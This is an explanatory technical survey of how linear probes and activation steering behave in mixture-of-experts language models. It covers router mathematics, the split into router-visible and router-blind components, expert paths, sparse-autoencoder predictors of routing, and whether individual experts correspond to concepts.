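# Linear probing and activation steering in mixture-of-experts language models

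## Mixture-of-experts layers, linear probes and steering vectors

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. The model runs only a few of these experts on each token (a word or part of a word). A dense model, the older and simpler design, uses every parameter on every token. The appeal of MoE models is mostly economic, since using fewer parameters per token takes less computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) presented Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token.

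Researchers often use linear probes to study what a language model represents internally, and steering vectors to change its behaviour without retraining it. A linear probe reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to those activations while the model runs, to push its output toward some behaviour. Both tools were developed on dense models, and both rely on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the activations also determine which parameters run.

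### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in Mixtral) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each one reads it and adds an output to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer of a dense model in this form:

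h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, h′ is the stream after attention, and h″ is what the next layer receives. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to a linear map plus a constant for any fixed input. Substituting each layer's equations into the next gives the stream at any depth as the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

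This additive structure makes the stream a convenient place to read and to intervene. A vector added at layer 10 is still a term in the sum at layer 30, although the layers in between may have added something that cancels it. The stream's structure also doesn't favor individual coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction, and there is no reason to expect it to align with a single coordinate.

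### How an MoE layer computes its output

An MoE layer keeps the attention step and replaces the single feed-forward network with N experts and a router. From here on, h is the vector that reaches the router at one token position, after attention has added its output.

The router is a matrix R with one row per expert. It produces the router logits, one raw score for each expert:

z = Rh

The score of expert i is thus the dot product of row i with h, which is large when h points in the direction of that row. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this single linear map as the standard router in current open-weight MoE models. The router is very small compared with the experts.

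The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest logits and skips the rest. To decide how much each selected expert contributes, it applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total so that the results are positive and sum to 1. For a selected expert i the gate weight is

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running over the selected experts.

Each selected expert Eᵢ processes h, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

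y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), with i running over the selected experts.

The layer adds y to the residual stream, where a dense model would add the output of its feed-forward network. Each expert is itself an ordinary feed-forward network. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined three models in which each expert maps h up to a set of neurons, uses a second matrix to set how strongly each neuron fires, and maps the result back down to the width of the residual stream.

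Suppose a layer has four experts, selects two, and the router logits for some token are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0. The layer runs experts 1 and 2. Since e²·⁰ is about 7.39 and e¹·⁵ about 4.48, the gate weights are 7.39/11.87 and 4.48/11.87, or about 0.62 and 0.38. Expert 3 contributes nothing, even though its logit is only 0.1 lower than expert 2's.

Not every model computes the weights this way. Mixtral takes the softmax over the selected logits only, as in the equations above. OLMoE, a fully open model that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, released with its training data and code, takes the softmax over all the experts first and then keeps the top k probabilities as they are. With the same four logits the two conventions give different weights:

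| Expert | Router logit | Gate weight, softmax after selection | Gate weight, softmax before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.4 | not run | not run |
| 4 | 0 | not run | not run |

Both conventions select the same two experts and give the same ratio between their weights. But under the second convention the weights sum to 0.70, because the denominator still includes the experts that did not run. If the logit of expert 4 rose from 0 to 1, the weights in the last column would fall to 0.40 and 0.24, while those in the column before it would not change. In OLMoE, an intervention on the hidden state can therefore change the size of an MoE layer's output by changing the logits of experts that do not run, which cannot happen in Mixtral.

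Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router selects. *EMO* (2026) gives the general form, in which the outputs of the shared experts Fⱼ enter the sum without any gate weight:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(h)

A shared expert behaves like the feed-forward network of a dense model, so a layer with shared experts has a fixed part and a part that varies with the routing. DeepSeekMoE, one of the models that Lo and colleagues studied, has two shared experts and 64 routed ones in each layer. But Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective in their training runs and left them out.

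The router selects experts separately for every token at every layer. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts, which allows 28 possible pairs per layer. OLMoE selects 8 of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. Training fits R along with all the other parameters, and developers commonly add a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues used such a penalty, together with a smaller one on large router logits. A router's choices therefore reflect pressure to spread tokens across experts as well as whatever helps to predict the next token, so some routing decisions may not be meaningful.

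### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with labels (true and false statements, say), runs them through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token position. The model's own parameters stay frozen. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to the recorded vectors:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the property holds. Training the probe means finding the weights w and the offset b. Accuracy on texts not used in training measures how well a single flat boundary in activation space separates the two classes. The vector w is perpendicular to that boundary and is one estimate of a concept direction, the direction along which the concept varies.

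The method came from outside language modelling. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points in the model. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the probes' image-classification error fell almost monotonically from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Researchers began probing language representations at about the same time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to work in 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings.

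A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and the random features of its early layers still cut the error from 8% to 2%. The information was already in the input, and the random features made it easier for a linear classifier to use. A probe can also memorise its training data. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on these from its accuracy on the real task. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which is a good part of the case for keeping probes linear.

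The other part is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. Linear probes succeed for a wide range of models and concepts, but some well-documented representations are not linear, including some that spread a concept over several interacting dimensions. When a linear probe fails, the model may lack the information or may encode it nonlinearly.

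### Steering vectors

The most common recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. A researcher takes two sets of texts that contrast in one respect, records the activations at the same layer for both, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h over set A) − mean(h over set B)

During inference the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. The weights w of a linear probe can also serve as a steering vector, but w and v generally point in different directions. The difference in means, v, joins the centres of the two sets. Logistic regression fits w to separate the sets as well as possible, so w tilts away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

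Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector from just two short prompts by subtracting the activations for one, such as "Hate", from those for the other, such as "Love". Earlier work had searched for each steering vector with a separate run of gradient descent. On the dense model GPT-2-XL, a wedding vector brought the topic into more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without steering. In the dense model OPT, a steering vector lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

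A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one matching the target behaviour and one opposing it, so the subtraction cancelled most of what was irrelevant. They added the averaged vector at every token position after the prompt. For corrigibility (willingness to accept changes by its developers), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which is dense like all Llama 2 models, gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Sycophancy hardly changed, scoring 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector that should have increased it. Both GPT-4 and human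 readers judged the model's free text to be worse at larger multipliers, which limited the usable range of α.

### Why reading is not the same as intervening

Researchers train a probe on stored activations after the model has been trained, and the probe plays no part in the model's computation. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show what later layers do with the same activations. Belinkov regards this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in experiments with synthetic data, probes recovered a property from a trained network well above chance even when the property was pure noise with respect to the network's task. Networks evidently retain information that they don't use, and in these experiments larger representations retained more of it.

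Language models also contain information that does not reach their answers. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a truthfulness direction in the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and used it to choose among answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This method reached up to 69.8% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Some of that gap comes from the scoring method, since asking the model to rate how truthful each answer was reached 59.2%, but this was still below the best result from the truthfulness direction.

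Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing the activations along it and observing the output. Zou and colleagues distinguish several such tests. Adding or subtracting the direction shows whether it has an effect. Projecting it out, so that h has no component along it, shows whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after complete removal shows whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. They also warn that a direction can detect a concept well but fail to control it. This is some reason to trust a direction more if it does both.

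Interventions also have weaknesses. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so a careful experiment compares the steering vector with random ones. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of equal length. A successful intervention shows that the vector has a causal influence, but not how it produces the effect. Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector may affect several features at once, or may produce the right behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the concept. Such pathways are usually hard to identify in a dense model, but in an MoE model the router is an obvious candidate because the vector also changes its input.

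### Two questions for MoE models

In a dense model, every token at a given layer passes through the same feed-forward network, so it is unsurprising if the network writes a concept along a common direction. In an MoE model, two tokens that express the same concept may pass through different experts, which have separate weights and could in principle write the concept along different directions. A linear probe would then have to detect several directions for one concept. However, all experts write into one residual stream, and later attention components and routers read it with the same weights whichever expert wrote to it, which should favour a shared format. Whether concepts remain linearly readable when tokens pass through different experts, and whether the router's scores also carry them, are empirical questions.

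An added vector can also change which experts run. Leaving normalisation aside, adding αv to h changes the router logits from Rh to Rh + αRv. In the example with four experts, suppose that this raises the logit of expert 3 from 1.4 to 1.6 and leaves the others unchanged. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, with a gate weight of 0.40, and the layer's output changes abruptly, however small the vector was. A dense feed-forward network has no such threshold. The effect of the swap depends on how differently the two experts would have processed the token, which varies between models. Lo and colleagues found that the outputs of different experts were mostly close to unrelated in DeepSeekMoE and very similar in Grok-1. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, so it can also reach the router of every later layer. Such a change in the selected experts or their gate weights is routing drift.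 When it occurs, a researcher who sees the model's behaviour change cannot tell from the output alone whether the concept direction or the new experts caused the change.

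## What the router reads from the residual stream

The routing drift a steering vector causes depends on how much of the vector affects the router logits. The router is a linear map, so this portion can be computed exactly for any single layer. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits the hidden state into a router-visible component, which determines the logits, and a router-blind component, which has no effect on them.

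### Deriving the split

Each of the N router logits in z = Rh is the dot product of h with one row of R. If a vector is orthogonal to every row, adding it to h leaves the logits and the routing unchanged, however large the vector is. The logits depend only on the component of h in the row space of R, which is the set of all weighted sums of the rows.

The rows are generally not at right angles to one another, so finding the part of h that lies in their row space takes a singular value decomposition:

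R = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are unit vectors in activation space, all at right angles to one another, which together span the row space. Their number is the rank of R, which cannot exceed N or the number of dimensions of h. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of R's response to each column of V, and U turns those responses into expert scores. The matrix P = VVᵀ projects any vector onto the row space, so

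h_vis = Ph

h_blind = h − Ph

Since VᵀV is the identity matrix, RP = R, so R h_blind = Rh − RPh = 0. The two components are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h. The method has no parameters to fit and needs only the router's weights.

Suppose a router has two experts, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the hidden state h is (2, 1, 5). The logits are 2 and 3, the visible component is (2, 1, 0) and the blind component is (0, 0, 5). Replacing the 5 with 500 would not change either logit. Raising the first number from 2 to 4 would add 2 to both logits, but this would not change the routing, because the ranking and the softmax depend only on differences between logits. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this redundancy by subtracting the average row from every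 row before the decomposition. This leaves at most N − 1 dimensions for N experts, and only the second number in the example. On four models, logits rebuilt from these dimensions selected exactly the same experts as the original router.

### How much of a direction is visible

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The visible subspace therefore has at most 128 dimensions, or 6.25% of the total. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions on average, so at most 6.25% of its squared length is expected to be visible. In a space this large, individual random directions rarely differ from that figure by more than a percentage point or two. The square root of 6.25% is 25%, so the visible part of a random vector is still about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

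The share is smaller in the other five models that Ye and colleagues studied:

| Model | Experts per layer | Dimensions | Largest expected visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.25% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |

These figures don't apply directly to steering vectors, because a concept direction is not random with respect to the router. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) explain why in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* by working out how training changes the router. Row i affects the loss only through its dot product with h, so the gradient of the loss with respect to row i is a multiple of h. Each token that the model sends to expert i therefore moves row i toward or away from that token's hidden state.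 After many steps, row i is roughly its starting value plus a weighted sum of the hidden states that went to expert i.

A difference-in-means vector is also a weighted sum of hidden states. If tokens that express a concept tend to go to particular experts, those experts' router rows probably contain some of the concept direction, and the share of it visible to the router could be far above 6.25%. If the concept is about equally common among the tokens of every expert, the share could be lower. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) provides related evidence. In all the models it examined, similar hidden states produced similar router logits, but dissimilar hidden states could produce similar or dissimilar ones.

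The router also tends to put larger weights on the coordinates of the hidden state that are larger on average. Ye and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.60 between the average size of each coordinate and the average size of the router weights that multiply it. They then trained probes to predict the top expert, the one with the highest logit, from only the largest 2% of coordinates. In the layers they list, these probes were right 31% to 78% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for probes on a random 2%. In OLMoE, probes on about 40 of the 2,048 coordinates identified the top expert roughly half the time. A steering vector with large entries in these coordinates would probably change the logits more than a random vector of the same length.

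However, some of a vector's visible share may have no effect on which experts run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in how training balanced the load across experts. With the usual penalty on uneven load, every token contributes to the update of every router row, and the rows became similar. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.57 and 0.63 in the three layers measured, against 0.13 to 0.32 in the model without the penalty. The component that all the rows share raises or lowers all the logits together, so it does not change the ranking of the experts. The split of Ye and colleagues still counts it as visible, but the centred version does not have this problem.

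Adding a vector v changes the logits by Rv. The size of this change relative to the gap between the logits of the last selected expert and the first one left out is a better measure than the visible share. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set stays the same if every centred logit changes by less than half this gap. In the earlier example with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0, the gap is 0.1, so changes below 0.05 leave the selection unchanged. For a token with a gap of 2, the limit is twenty times as large.

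### Where the guarantee stops

The blind component has exactly zero effect on the logits, but only if h is the vector that enters the router. In current transformers a normalisation step stands between the residual stream and the router, and researchers often add steering vectors before it. The common version divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Writing x for the stream before this step, the logits are

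z = RGx / s(x)

where G is the diagonal matrix of learned constants and s(x) is the root-mean-square size of x. For an added vector v to be blind here it has to satisfy RGv = 0, so the matrix to decompose is RG and not R.

Even then, v usually changes the size of the stream. The new logits are cz, where c = s(x)/s(x + v). Because c is positive, the logits keep their order and the same experts run, but their gate weights change. If v makes the stream 25% larger, c is 0.8, and the two gate weights in the example go from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.60 and 0.40.

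The ranking of the experts is guaranteed to stay the same only if the router has no bias term. Some developers balance the load by adding a separate bias to each expert's score before selection, as Ahrac and colleagues describe and DeepSeek-V3 does. Normalisation rescales the logits but not these biases. Suppose expert 3 in the example has a bias of 0.09 and the others have none. Expert 3 then scores 1.49 and expert 2 scores 1.5. When the logits are scaled by c = 0.8, expert 3 scores 1.21 and expert 2 scores 1.20, so expert 3 runs in place of expert 2, even though the blind vector affects the logits only through normalisation.

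The split also applies to only one layer at a time. A vector added at the start of a layer passes through attention before it reaches that layer's router, and attention may make a blind vector partly visible. A vector added after attention reaches the selected experts, which process it nonlinearly and write the result into the stream. The next router then reads both that result and the original vector through a different matrix, with a different visible subspace. For this reason, *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which steers with vectors projected onto the blind subspace, adds a correction at later layers.

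The experts receive both the visible and blind components of the hidden state, so the two are less separate in function than Ye and colleagues' names for them, "control" and "content", suggest. Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts use the visible component in OLMoE. They kept the selected experts and their gate weights fixed and removed from each expert's input only the part along that expert's router row. In 15 of the 16 layers, the loss rose by 1.6 to 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed one of 32 other directions taken from the same experts' weights. The experts evidently compute with the same directions that the router uses to select them, so removing the visible component from a steering vector may also weaken its intended effect.

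### What each component predicts

Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through their six models, which range from 7 to 106 billion parameters. They trained probes on each component to predict a token's top expert, at the same layer and at the next one:

| Input to the probe | Top expert at this layer | Top expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible component | about 99% | about 35% |
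| Router-blind component | about 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy of the probe on the visible component is a check on the method. The top expert is the one with the largest of N linear scores, all of which depend only on that component, so a linear classifier can reproduce the choice almost perfectly. The 67% accuracy on the blind component is more interesting because that component cannot influence the choice. A probe on it can still predict the expert because it contains features that tend to occur together with the visible ones. Ye and colleagues state that any such relationship is purely correlational.

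The paper interprets the next-layer results as a hand-off, in which the experts at one layer turn blind content into a signal visible to the next layer's router. The results fit this account but are correlational. The comparison is also uneven, because the blind component has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions as the visible one, depending on the model, and the paper reports no probe on a slice of the blind component with the same number of dimensions as the visible one. The paper's claim that the visible component holds almost no information about the next layer's expert seems too strong, since the probe on that component is right 35% of the time, while guessing uniformly among 32 to 128 experts would be right 1% to 3% of the time.

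Their evidence on stability has the same problem. The blind component had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 from one layer to the next, while the visible component changed much more. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B the blind subspaces of two adjacent layers share at least 1,792 of 2,048 dimensions. The blind component would therefore be expected to have a high similarity if the stream as a whole changes slowly.

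Labzin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching the visible dimensions with an equal number of principal components, the directions along which the residual stream varies most. They measured how well a linear map predicted each set's state at the next layer and how many of the selected experts each set could recover at the current layer. The principal components were easier to predict, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.37 to 0.54 for the visible dimensions. But they recovered only 40% to 80% of the selected experts, while the visible dimensions recovered about 99% or more. Because both sets had the same number of dimensions, the difference in predictability supports the claim that the visible signal changes faster than the bulk of the stream.

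The change from layer to layer is also more regular than it looks. Ye and colleagues describe the visible signal as rotating, so that each layer sorts tokens along a new axis. Labzin and colleagues rotated each layer's visible coordinates to match those of the other layers as closely as possible on the same tokens, then fitted a single linear map for all transitions between adjacent layers. This map's R² was 0.39 to 0.71 across four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.22 without the alignment. It did 79% to 90% as well as a separate map for each pair of layers. Much of the rotation therefore comes from each router having its own coordinate system.

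They also tested this with an intervention. In layers 9 to 13 of a Granite model, replacing the visible state with the one their shared map predicted raised the language-modelling loss by 0.007, while the same procedure in a random subspace of equal size raised it by 0.150. In OLMoE, reducing the visible state to its two leading dimensions raised the loss by 0.593, compared with 0.118 for all 63 dimensions. So a few large coordinates predict the top expert fairly well but are not enough to reproduce the routing the model needs.

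Ye and colleagues also probed both components for the language of the text, the token's identity and its position in the sequence. In all six models the blind component carried more information about each of these, and the difference was largest in the middle layers and smaller in the earliest and last ones. Since the blind component makes up 94% to 99% of the dimensions, some difference would appear even if the information were spread at random. The pattern across depth is harder to explain by size alone, because the number of dimensions is the same at every layer.

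### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues define a token's expert path as the sequence of its top experts across layers, leaving out the other experts that also run. They took about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish and grouped those that shared an identical path through layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The top expert in a single layer is one of 32, which sorts tokens only coarsely, but nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths.

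Many of the groups combined related words from different languages. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, another contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese, and a third contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. The researchers also followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different paths, although the token is the same.

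To find out which component this structure comes from, they sorted the hidden states at each layer into 32 clusters, separately for the visible component, the blind component and the full state. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters across layers 8 to 16, sampled 100 groups of each kind and counted the different tokens among ten examples from each group. Groups averaged 4.3 unique tokens for the visible component, 1.1 for the blind component and 1.4 for the full state. The blind component's groups were mostly repetitions of one token, while the visible component's groups contained different tokens with a similar function.

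At least 95% of the groups from each source passed an automated interpretability check, so the visible component is not unusual in producing groups that people can understand. It differs from the other sources in discarding much of the token's identity. It is unclear how much of this comes from what the router learned and how much from the component's small size. In GPT-OSS-20B, the visible component has 32 dimensions and the blind component has 2,848. The obvious control would be to cluster a random 32-dimensional slice of the blind component. The path results are also correlational. Tokens with similar meanings have similar hidden states, which would lead them to similar experts whether or not the path contributes to how the model processes meaning. Testing whether it does requires forcing tokens onto different paths.

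### Sparse-autoencoder features as predictors of routing

The visible subspace shows where the router gets its information, but its dimensions have no labels. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate labels. This small network rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used such features to predict and describe routing in OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B. The OLMoE dictionary has 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. The GPT-OSS-20B dictionary has 131,072, with 128 active on each token in the main version.

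For each expert, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the router would select it. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found and has a maximum of 1. In both models, each expert runs on 12.5% of tokens on average, so always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22.

| Input to the classifier | OLMoE, layer 11 | GPT-OSS-20B, layer 12 |
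|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest coordinates of the stream | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Largest principal components | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The last three rows use the same number of active inputs per token. Without this limit, a linear probe could be nearly perfect, since it would have access to the whole vector at the router's input. The comparison therefore shows which type of input describes routing most compactly, and its result depends on the quality of the autoencoder. At layer 16 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the autoencoder left 19% of the variance unexplained, its features scored 0.44 and the largest coordinates scored 0.56.

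In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores for the current token fell from 0.47 at layer 4 to 0.30 at layer 12, then rose to 0.37 at layer 20. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that token identity matters least to the router in the middle layers, although it still matters there.

Routing also depended on many features at once. At layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, keeping only one active feature per token reduced the score from 0.73 to 0.19, while keeping 32 reduced it to 0.63. This is compatible with the finding that 2% of coordinates predict the top expert fairly well if many features share the same few large coordinates. Such sharing is plausible because the dictionary has about 45 times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

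Lasy and colleagues then looked for the features that matter most to each expert. For small sets of features, ranking them by a gradient-based estimate of how much removing each feature would reduce the expert's lead over its competitors worked better than ranking them by the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the expert's router row. Whether a concept affects routing therefore depends on its strength on actual tokens and the scores of the competing experts, as well as on how closely its direction matches the router rows.

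The features that predicted a given expert usually covered several subjects. Lasy and colleagues sorted the feature descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. At layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B, the 20 best predictors of an expert fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with 1 for a single theme and about 16.6 for random assignment. The features that predicted one expert at layer 12 covered words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and the names of electronic components. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation. They suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little loss because they seldom occur together, and that the pressure to balance load within small batches spreads related tokens over different experts.

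A language model given these features and example texts wrote descriptions of when each expert runs. A second language model used the descriptions to predict routing on new texts, with F1 scores of 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of frequent tokens. About half of the positive predictions for GPT-OSS-20B were wrong. The gradient estimates are approximate, and the study did not remove features from the running model to see whether routing changed.

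### Earlier expert choices

A token's earlier experts help predict its next ones, which suggests that the visible signal is not entirely new at each layer. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, predicted the router logits at layer 12 of OLMoE from the experts selected at earlier layers. The selection at layer 11 alone gave an R² of 0.599. Adding the three layers before it raised this to 0.647, and using all eleven earlier layers gave 0.665.

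They repeated the comparison in a preregistered test on JetMoE, a model that selects 2 of 8 experts. Using the selections from four earlier layers instead of one raised R² from 0.209 to 0.352 at layer 12 and from 0.139 to 0.344 at layer 20. The older selections appear to add information that the latest selection does not contain, even in a form that a linear probe would miss. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the prediction from the latest selection by less than 0.01, while giving that network the older selections improved it by 0.17 and 0.22.

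Each router reads only the current hidden state, so this result does not mean that routers have a memory. A list of selected experts is a very compressed record of that state, without even the logits, so older selections add information about what the state contains. Li and colleagues say that their findings do not establish causal memory. The samples were also small, with 512 tokens for fitting and 256 for testing, all from Wikipedia text.

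They also tried to use the routing history by training a policy to choose among five routing options at layer 12 of OLMoE. Always choosing the best option would have reduced the loss from 2.692 to 2.647. The policy with access to the experts' earlier contributions reached 2.691, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

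## Whether individual experts correspond to concepts

Expert-level steering changes a model's behaviour by activating or deactivating chosen experts. This makes sense only if some experts have a special connection to the behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Part of the disagreement comes from running together three claims. Taking chemistry as the concept, they are:

- The selection claim: the router selects the expert more often on chemistry than on other text.
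- The output claim: the expert's output has a component along the chemistry direction, so the expert adds chemistry to the residual stream.
- The removal claim: without the expert, the model gets worse at chemistry but not at much else.

An expert may run on text about a concept, write along the concept's direction, or be necessary for correct answers about the concept, but none of these implies the others. An expert could run on every chemical formula and add almost nothing to the residual stream. It could write along the chemistry direction while several other experts do the same, so that removing it would have little effect. Removing an expert could also ruin chemistry answers because the expert does something necessary for processing every kind of text.

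### Neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue in detail that experts are interpretable units, starting with the neurons inside them. In dense models, a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. An expert processes only some of the tokens, so it may have fewer concepts to represent, and more of its neurons may respond to only one.

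The researchers tested this with k-sparse probing, which restricts a linear probe to k neurons. Here k is the number of neurons, not the number of selected experts. They compared each neuron's mean activation on tokens with and without the concept, kept the k neurons with the largest absolute difference, and fit a logistic regression to those alone. If a probe on one neuron does nearly as well as a probe on 64, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. If the score climbs slowly as k grows, the concept is spread over many neurons.

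The study covered six MoE models, six dense models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code, and surface features such as capital letters. It used 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive. Each expert was probed only on the tokens routed to it, and the reported score was that of the best expert in the best layer, or of the best layer for a dense model. Experts had higher F1 scores on nearly every concept, and the gap was largest at k = 1. OLMoE also beat a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters, so total size does not explain the gap. Among the MoE models, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

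Some of this advantage may come from the method. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, and the search covered 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B. Each expert's test set was also small, because an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens and the test set was a quarter of those. Filtering by routing can also unbalance the classes. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that always predicts positive has an F1 score of 0.97. These effects probably grow as routing becomes sparser, and the paper attributes this same trend to cleaner neurons. The concepts were also simple, and it is unclear whether the result extends to refusal or honesty, which researchers are more likely to want to steer.

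### What experts add to the residual stream

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. They measured an expert's activity on a token as its gate weight times the length of its output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖, because a selected expert may add very little to the residual stream. For each expert, they took 40 short text snippets in which this activity peaked highest. They gave a language model 20 of these snippets, along with the output tokens that the expert promoted most, and had it write a one-sentence description. In a second call, the same model used the description to judge ten new snippets from that expert and ten from other experts in the layer.

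Most of the experts tested, from 14 layers of three models, had F1 scores above 0.8, whereas always answering "yes" would score 0.67. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, another completed the endings of chemical names, and a third supplied the vocabulary of role-playing games. The paper concludes that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad domains, such as biology, or in particular tokens.

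These scores are much higher than the 0.60 that Lasy and colleagues' descriptions reached for OLMoE. But Lasy and colleagues predicted routing on ordinary text, while Herbst and colleagues used snippets in which the expert was unusually active. A short description may therefore fit an expert's strongest contributions much better than its typical ones. This would be consistent with the mixture of subjects that Lasy and colleagues found for single experts. Ye and colleagues' groups of related words are not evidence against this, because they came from whole expert paths rather than single experts.

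For example, one OLMoE expert received the description "Activates on specific characters to predict the second half of common abbreviations" because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", and the description missed 70% of the test snippets.

Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution to check the descriptions against the model's output. This method computes the dot product of the vector an expert adds to the residual stream and the output vector of a target word, treating the final normalisation as linear. The result is the expert's direct contribution to that word's score. They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 prompts each, written to match the descriptions. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room".

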